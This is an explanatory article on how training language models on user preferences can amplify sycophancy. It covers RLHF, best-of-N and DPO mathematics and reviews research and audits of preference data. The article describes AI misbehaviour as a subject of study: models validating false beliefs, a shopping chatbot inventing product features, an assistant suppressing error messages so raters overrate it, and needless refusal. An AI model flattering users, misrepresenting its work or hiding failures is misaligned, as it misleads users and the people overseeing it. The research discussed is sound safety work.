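# User preference and harm in AI training: what happens when models are optimised to be liked

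## How preference and harm are measured and used in training

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to answer people. Part of this training uses preference signals, evidence of which outputs people choose, rate highly or keep using. For example, a paid judge picks the better of two answers, or a user presses a thumbs-up button. Developers rely on these signals because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because people recognise a good answer more easily than they compose one. But an answer can please its reader and still do harm. Measuring how often that happens, and whether training makes it more frequent, requires a harm metric, which scores the damage or risk in an output or in its effects.

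A user might tell a chatbot that they have taken blood pressure tablets for six months, feel fine, and want to stop. A validating answer congratulates them on listening to their body and agrees that stopping makes sense. A correcting answer explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, that feeling fine may mean the tablets are working, and that the user should talk to their prescriber before stopping. Both answers are polite and fluent, and the chatbot's training largely determines which one it gives.

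### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised edition November 2026) gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. Given the message about the tablets, such a model might add three more forum posts from other patients.

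In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers that people or stronger models have written. This teaches it to reply in the right format. The model can still produce either answer about the tablets, and preference training then changes how often it gives each one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, set the pattern for training on human preferences. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. It then used the contractors' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts which output people prefer. Finally, it used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Training a reward model and then using its scores to train the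 language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Lambert describes later pipelines that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and that merge several specialist models into one. A program can check a proof or run a test suite, but it cannot grade the answer about the tablets that way, so assessing advice and tone still requires judgment. Another language model now often provides that judgment in place of a person, although Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company combines, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

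### From a choice to a score

An annotator who reads both answers about the tablets and clicks on one has supplied very little information. To turn many such clicks into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

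$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose the validating answer, the gap that fits their votes is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 in favour of validation. The absolute level of the scores has no meaning, since adding ten points to both would not change any prediction.

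In practice nobody collects a hundred votes on every pair. Developers take a language model, fit it with an output that returns a single number, and adjust it over many thousands of pairs to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. A reward model fitted like this picks up whatever features separate winners from losers across the whole dataset. If agreeable answers win often enough on questions about poems and holiday plans, the validating answer about the tablets may score well even though no annotator ever saw it.

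The score is also imprecise. Lambert notes that some early projects let annotators grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grades to a win or loss for training. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its social chat characters. It reports that a reward model fitted to comparisons up to September 2024 predicted only 50–51% of annotators' choices in later batches of live chat, about the same as random guessing.

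### Optimising against the score

RLHF trains the language model to score well without letting it wander too far from where it began. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

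Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper the drift and the harder the push towards high reward. (Lambert, like much of the literature, multiplies the penalty by $\beta$ instead, so there a larger value means less pressure.)

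The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model validates the plan to stop the tablets 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.85, as above. The model then validates the plan 37% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a language model optimised too strongly for its score can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so if that model already validates a fifth of such plans, the penalty does nothing to lower that share.

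Best-of-N uses the same reward model without retraining. The system draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. If 20% of the starting model's answers are validating and every validating answer outscores every correcting one, the system will return a validating answer 59% of the time at N = 4 and 97% of the time at N = 16. N therefore controls how strongly the reward model influences the output, as $\beta$ does in RLHF. Developers also fine-tune models on the highest-scoring answers, a procedure they call rejection sampling.

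Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It has the same objective as RLHF, and uses the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities as the reward. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall during training, with the rejected one's falling further. If annotators tend to prefer validating answers, a model trained with DPO also learns that preference.

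### Who judges, and what they can see

Annotator feedback comes from people a developer pays to compare outputs. They see the conversation and usually two or more answers side by side, so they can notice when one mentions a risk that another omits. But they have no contact with the user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that its labellers had not written the prompts and might misread what the writer wanted. An annotator comparing the two answers about the tablets does not know the diagnosis or whether a doctor has already agreed to the plan, and will never learn what the user did.

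The instructions given to judges also matter. Some developers gather separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets. The judge's role differs between them, so the same pair of answers could be judged differently in each. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open platform. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

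User feedback comes from the person the output was written for. That person knows their own circumstances, but usually sees only one answer and has often asked because they cannot judge the matter themselves. Users also seldom react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. These reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and users often sent them to close a conversation warmly. Users seldom rewarded a refusal, even a justified one.

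Developers measure engagement by logging what users do, without asking for their judgement. One signal that Nie and colleagues tried was whether people replied within ten minutes. Their stated goal was to increase how widely and deeply people used the characters. Since no one can optimise such totals directly, they relied mainly on annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were, then tested each new model in week-long trials with randomly assigned users. Approval and continued use are somewhat correlated. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the percentage of first-day messages with a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But developers cannot tell from a log of return visits whether a user comes back each evening with sensible questions or has stopped taking their tablets and comes back for reassurance.

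Almost all of these signals are collected before anyone knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating at the end of a conversation is therefore partly a prediction, which the answer itself can distort. For example, a confident, validating answer makes stopping the tablets look safe, and the rating reflects that impression. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally analyses a related problem, in which a model can learn to make its results look better than they are because raters see only part of what happened but the training method assumes they saw everything.

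### Kinds of harm metric

Harm is harder to score than preference because much of it happens only once people use the text. OpenAI's labellers at first marked whether an InstructGPT output was "potentially harmful". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the company dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Labellers then checked narrower criteria, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

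Many developers automate these checks with a classifier, a model that scores how unsafe an output is. Classifiers are practical to run on millions of answers, but they detect only what their training examples covered. One built to catch violent or sexual content would pass the validating answer about the tablets. A classifier can also reflect human preference. The safety model that Han and colleagues used learned from pairs of outputs that expert annotators had compared for safety violations, so it too encodes people's choices, though they were judging safety rather than which answer they liked.

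A rubric grader is a language model that applies written criteria. The one Bhattacharjee and colleagues built first uses reference information about the user's claim, which may be valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or one of three other types. It then sorts the response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The idea that feeling fine shows the tablets are unnecessary would count as invalid or unsupported, so the grader would flag the validating answer. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples, and experts' agreed labels on 93% of 99 held-out ones. That is good agreement, but human judgments remain the standard, and a mistake in the claim's label carries over into the verdict.

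Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. The result is usually reported as a success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output. In the tablets example, testers might send hundreds of variants of the prompt, some insistent and some claiming medical training, and count how often the model endorses stopping. A person or an automated system has to judge which outputs are harmful, so the rate reflects any errors that judge makes. It also rises or falls with the testers' skill, and it can leave out ordinary users entirely, such as the person with the tablets. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that the safety tests able to block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

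The most direct metric is what happens to people. For the tablets, that would mean checking whether users stopped taking them and what their blood pressure was three months later. Such studies are slow and raise ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues used a simpler setting in which a chatbot advises a shopper. The shopper's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature they needed. If it has the feature, utility is the lowest available price for a suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers recorded satisfaction separately, since it can differ from utility, and in a study with human participants they also counted how often people regretted their decision.

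Measuring harm alone can mislead in the opposite direction. A chatbot that declined to discuss medicines at all would never endorse stopping the tablets, but it would give the user no information about them. Alongside harm, testers have to count over-refusal, which means declining or hedging on harmless requests.

### Sycophancy, and agreement that is not sycophantic

Researchers in this area have studied sycophancy more than any other harm. A sycophantic model agrees with, flatters or validates a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Usage of the term varies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues for a popular definition, the tendency to give responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one research team replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions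 of the same preprint. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy precisely enough for proofs. They let $A(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, and define a model's sycophancy as the average of $A$ over prompts in which that stance, stated or implied, is false.

The restriction to false stances matters because agreement is often right. If the tablets were a ten-day course that ended yesterday, or the prescriber had already approved the plan, telling the user they can stop would be accurate. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that must all hold for an answer to count as sycophantic: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. The validating answer meets all three. An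 answer that says it is good to hear the user feels well, and then explains why stopping could be a mistake, does not meet the third condition.

Measurements do not always reflect this distinction. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separate giving way on substance from what other researchers call social sycophancy, which covers validation, indirect phrasing and a positive tone. They had a language model rewrite online comments telling people that they had behaved badly, so that the comments acknowledged the other person's point of view. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. The experiment covers only moral advice from a single forum, but it implies that in the tablets example, the kindest version of the correcting answer would score worse on a metric that counts validating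 phrases. A reported rise in social sycophancy after training may therefore partly be a rise in tactful disagreement.

Sycophancy is only one way a liked answer can do harm. A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by inventing a product feature, and a companion chatbot can earn one by encouraging a harmful wish. Both are examples of feedback gaming, which means earning good ratings in ways that do not serve the rater. Other possible harms include compliance with dangerous requests and emotional dependence. Each harm needs its own metric. Checking the product listing exposes an invented feature, but dependence builds over weeks and would not show up in any single answer.

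## Theory: when a preference reward increases a harmful behaviour

Training a model on what people like makes a harmful behaviour more common only if the reward scores that behaviour well compared with the other answers the starting model might give. Shapira and colleagues stated this as a theorem about sycophancy and gave a short proof.

### The covariance condition

Let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the harmful behaviour, and 0 when it does not. Since the optimal RLHF policy reweights the starting answers by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, it shows the behaviour at a rate of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$ is the average weight. Subtracting the starting rate gives

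$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The middle numerator is, by definition, the covariance between the behaviour and the weight, and $Z$ is always positive. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight than answers that don't. If $p$ is the behaviour's starting rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it, the rate changes by $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$.

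The same formula applies to behaviours other than sycophancy, such as inventing product features, refusing needlessly and citing sources accurately. For sycophancy, $g$ marks agreement with a false belief, and the change is averaged over prompts that contain such a belief.

One of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues used asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks it can. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers earn a reward of 1.0, and corrections earn 0.5. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the trained model agrees at a rate of

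$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1.65} \approx 0.41$$

At $\beta = 4$ the rate is 76%. If the two rewards change places, the same optimisation pressure drives agreement down:

| Optimisation | Agreement earns 1.0, correction 0.5 | Agreement earns 0.5, correction 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 41% | 21% |
| RLHF, β = 4 | 76% | 5% |
| Best-of-16 | 99.7% | practically 0% |

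The condition simplifies under weak pressure. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap between the mean reward for agreeing and the mean reward for correcting. The direction of the change then depends only on which mean is higher. In the example, the approximation gives 40.5% at $\beta = 1$, close to the exact 41.4%. At $\beta = 10$ it gives an impossible 135%, so it can indicate the direction of the change but is a guide to its size only when $\beta$ is small.

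Best-of-N follows the same logic with a different weight. The system returns an answer only if the other $N-1$ draws all score no higher. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Ignoring ties, Shapira and colleagues show that the behaviour's rate changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

This result describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the RLHF formula describes an ideal optimum that real training only approaches. Best-of-N also depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, the system returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. With 16 draws, the probability of that is $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%.

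### What the behaviour competes with

Real models give more than two kinds of answer, and a harmful kind can become more common even when the reward model scores the good kind higher. Suppose 60% of the starting answers are vague and get a reward of 0, 20% correct the user and get 1.0, and 20% agree with the user and get 0.9. At $\beta = 2$, corrections rise to 45% and agreement to 37%, while vague answers fall to 18%. A developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would see a large improvement and miss the rise in agreement.

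Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this pattern in a simulated robot arm. They trained it to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scored camera images. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings barely changed. Most of the arm's early failures had achieved little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. On a block-stacking task, the team used the untrained policy's attempts to predict in which of three layouts training would make the arm stack the wrong block more often. Training then raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not raise them in the other two. A robot arm differs greatly from a chatbot,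 but the experiment tested the reweighting formula on full reinforcement learning, and the team made its predictions in advance.

### Extreme scores and confident models

Because the weight is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a large difference in averages. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, 19 in 20 agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining one, perhaps unusually warm and eloquent, scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.15, and training at $\beta = 1$ reduces agreement from 30% to 24%. But agreement rises to 55% at $\beta = 2$ and to 98% at $\beta = 4$, almost all of it in the eloquent style. Best-of-N shows the same reversal, with agreement falling to 7% at N = 4 and rising to 62% at N = 64. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which weak optimisation makes a model more sycophantic but stronger optimisation makes it less so, because a rare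 correction scores very highly. A test under weak optimisation can therefore wrongly predict whether strong optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy.

How much the KL penalty can achieve also depends on how extreme the scores become. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards made up of true usefulness plus an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, so that huge values are rare but not vanishingly rare, a model can get unlimited reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. If usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful. The two open reward models they examined gave scores that looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about the most extreme failure, but they add that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.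 It fails when a reward model overrates agreement, because the error then depends on whether the answer corrects the user.

The same reward affects some prompts much less than others because of the factor $p(1-p)$. A model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has a $p$ close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. If the starting model agrees about muscle and fat only 1% of the time, the rewards that produced 76% agreement at $\beta = 4$ produce 7%. But the same model would agree 60% of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 15% of the time under best-of-16. Only a model with a $p$ of exactly zero would never agree, however strongly it was optimised. Reweighting also cannot explain why the starting model agreed at all, so that part of its sycophancy must have another origin.

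### From raters' choices to the reward

So far the reward has been taken as given. To find out why it might favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which a rater chooses between an answer $y_1$ that agrees with the user's false belief and an answer $y_0$ that corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, cannot directly reveal which group raters prefer. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that raters choose agreement, and then average:

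$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting. This is because, under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds of the choice, so averaging the log-odds over mixed pairs gives the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses. Together with the weak-pressure condition, this result links the raters' bias to the trained model's behaviour. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example corresponds to raters who choose agreement 62% of the time. At $\beta = 4$, that modest preference raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

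Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth endorses something so alarming that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09. Very weak optimisation would make this model less sycophantic. Slightly stronger optimisation would make it more sycophantic, because training can suppress the alarming answers and keep the mild ones. In this example, agreement exceeds its original rate once $\beta$ passes about 0.1, and reaches 37% at $\beta = 1$.

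Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly either. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which $B(x)$ is positive but the best-fitting reward still favours correction. They also prove that the reward gap has the same sign as $B(x)$ if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average.

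The bias is a preference for whatever the user believes. Raters can favour the supportive answer whether the user is on the left or the right, so a dataset that balances political opinions may still teach a reward model that agreement is good. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A more accurate reward model would not remove the bias, because the bias is part of the raters' preferences.

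### Raters who cannot see what the model did

Raters who don't favour flattery can still reward harmful behaviour if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* models raters as forming a belief about the part they can't see and basing their judgement on it. In this model, standard RLHF maximises how good the behaviour looks to the raters.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. When errors are visible, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Now suppose the assistant hides its errors, and a rater who sees a log with no success or error message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. The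 rater then values a failure at −0.5 and the average attempt at 2.75. Installations succeed no more often than before, and the user no longer learns when one fails. In the covariance theorem's terms, hiding errors covaries with the reward.

The paper defines two ways this can go wrong, both measured against the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the model scores better with raters and makes them overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that raters underestimate its results less, for instance by producing a long log that nobody wanted to prove that an installation worked. The paper proves that when what happened determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures. The result extends to DPO.

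Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind them being switched off. Building the rater's limited view into the reward learning produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where the ordinary method had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. The theory is pessimistic in assuming that raters don't know how the model tends to behave. An ideally rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaved would not be fooled on average. Human raters fall well short of that, but they may become more suspicious with experience.

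### Raters who judge before the consequences arrive

A rater can see the whole conversation and still lack the fact that matters most, because it lies in the future. Liang and colleagues describe a rating given at that point as a foresight value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $U(s)$ is the benefit the user will get if the world is in state $s$, and $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the user's belief about the world, given their state of mind $z$ after the conversation. The answer can raise this value by making the user more optimistic, without improving the outcome. Hindsight value instead uses a forecast that the conversation did not influence.

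To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of each conversation. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the shopper's true utility fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A language model supplied the ratings, so this part of the study shows the effect of the incentive but doesn't measure how strongly human raters would create it.

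The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of two chatbots, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second. For the first chatbot, the study found no significant correlation between how satisfied people were initially and how well they had actually done. Buyers in this imaginary shop learned the outcome within minutes, but people who take medical or financial advice could wait years.

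### When the reward model misreads the raters

A reward model may also misrepresent raters who judge well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the standard experiment, which used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a decline known as overoptimisation. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. Limiting that distance is also a poor guard against sycophancy. In the muscle example, agreement rises from 30% to 76% with a divergence of only 0.45 nats, less than the 0.64 that best-of-4 selection normally produces.

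*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how the curve arises. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It looks reliable on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but it scores the rare bad answer slightly above the good one. Under best-of-N, average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.47 with a hundred, when the system returns the bad answer 87% of the time. In RLHF, where the size of the score difference matters, $\beta$ would have to reach about 160 before the bad answer became as common as the good one. Whether a small scoring error does any damage can therefore depend on the optimisation method.

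Later work has extended and qualified the finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. They prove that, under broad conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Optimising against an imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. An error does damage only if it favours particular behaviours,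 that is, if it covaries with them.

More preference data reduces this kind of error, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. They also advise letting the permitted distance from the starting model grow in line with $\log M$, since going further risks overoptimisation. Neither step changes the bias $B(x)$, which is a property of the raters, and with more data a reward model learns a biased preference more accurately.

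### Direction and size

The theory predicts fairly well whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether a reward model scored agreeing or correcting answers higher on average. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. When they applied best-of-N to a different language model, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the effect similarly depended on the reward when they trained models to emphasise or suppress 20 randomly chosen values. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasising "clinical precision" produced less.

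The size of the effect is harder to predict. The theorems about raters assume a reward model with unlimited data, and the RLHF formula assumes that training reaches its exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and overoptimisation could alter the effect. Even if the assumptions held, the outcome would depend on how often the starting model already shows the behaviour, the full spread of scores and how many users' prompts contain a false belief. A reward gap also can't be interpreted without knowing the optimisation pressure, $\beta$, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. With the gap of 0.5 from the muscle example, agreement rises from 30% to 31% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 98% at $\beta = 10$.

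## Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers can look for the bias $B(x)$ directly. Preference datasets record which answers raters chose, and anyone who can run a reward model can compare its scores for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. These audits usually find some reward for agreement, but it is often small, and much of it is for agreeing with users who are right.

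### Early evidence from Anthropic

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first tested the behaviour of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it (feedback sycophancy). They answered factual questions less accurately when the user suggested a wrong answer (answer sycophancy). When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked (mimicry sycophancy). When a user questioned an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

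To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal. On new comparisons, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time, so the features seem to cover much of what a reward model can learn from these choices.

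Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer won. It stayed near the top when the team left out parts of the data or removed other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. The strongest features changed an answer's chance of winning by about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would win at most about 56 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

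The regression doesn't show how much of this agreement was a fault. A single question had GPT-4 judge which answer better matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian counts as a match, and so does an answer that endorses a conspiracy theory the user believes. Holding truthfulness equal removes some of the difference between these two cases, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

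The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis, and compared answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the error usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access and had not written the prompts, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

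This test was deliberately severe. For each misconception, the team sampled 4,096 answers endorsing it and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, to imitate a very persuasive flatterer. They describe no such selection for the corrections. They also ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. On the hardest ones, the reward model may have shared Claude 2's mistakes, in which case its scores reflect factual errors more than a preference for agreement.

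Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When the team applied best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, both answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy rose. The covariance condition allows mimicry to move in opposite directions under the same reward model, because the direction depends on which answers the starting model tends to give, and the two procedures started from different models. The prompts and the optimisation method also differed, and the team left the explanation to later work.

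A further comparison showed that the reward model could have reduced sycophancy more than it did. The researchers placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and had the reward model score the answers again. Best-of-N sampling consistently gave less sycophantic answers with these scores than with the ordinary ones. In another test, they told a model to be sycophantic about the hardest misconceptions and selected the best of 4,096 answers. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, while a perfect judge of truth would have picked one for about 25%.

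### Separating deserved agreement from flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited human choices again in October 2026, this time taking account of whether the user was right. They applied their rubric grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept only interactions in which the user had made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. They used the grader's seven response types as a scale of agreeability. Their main measure, the margin, is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

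| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
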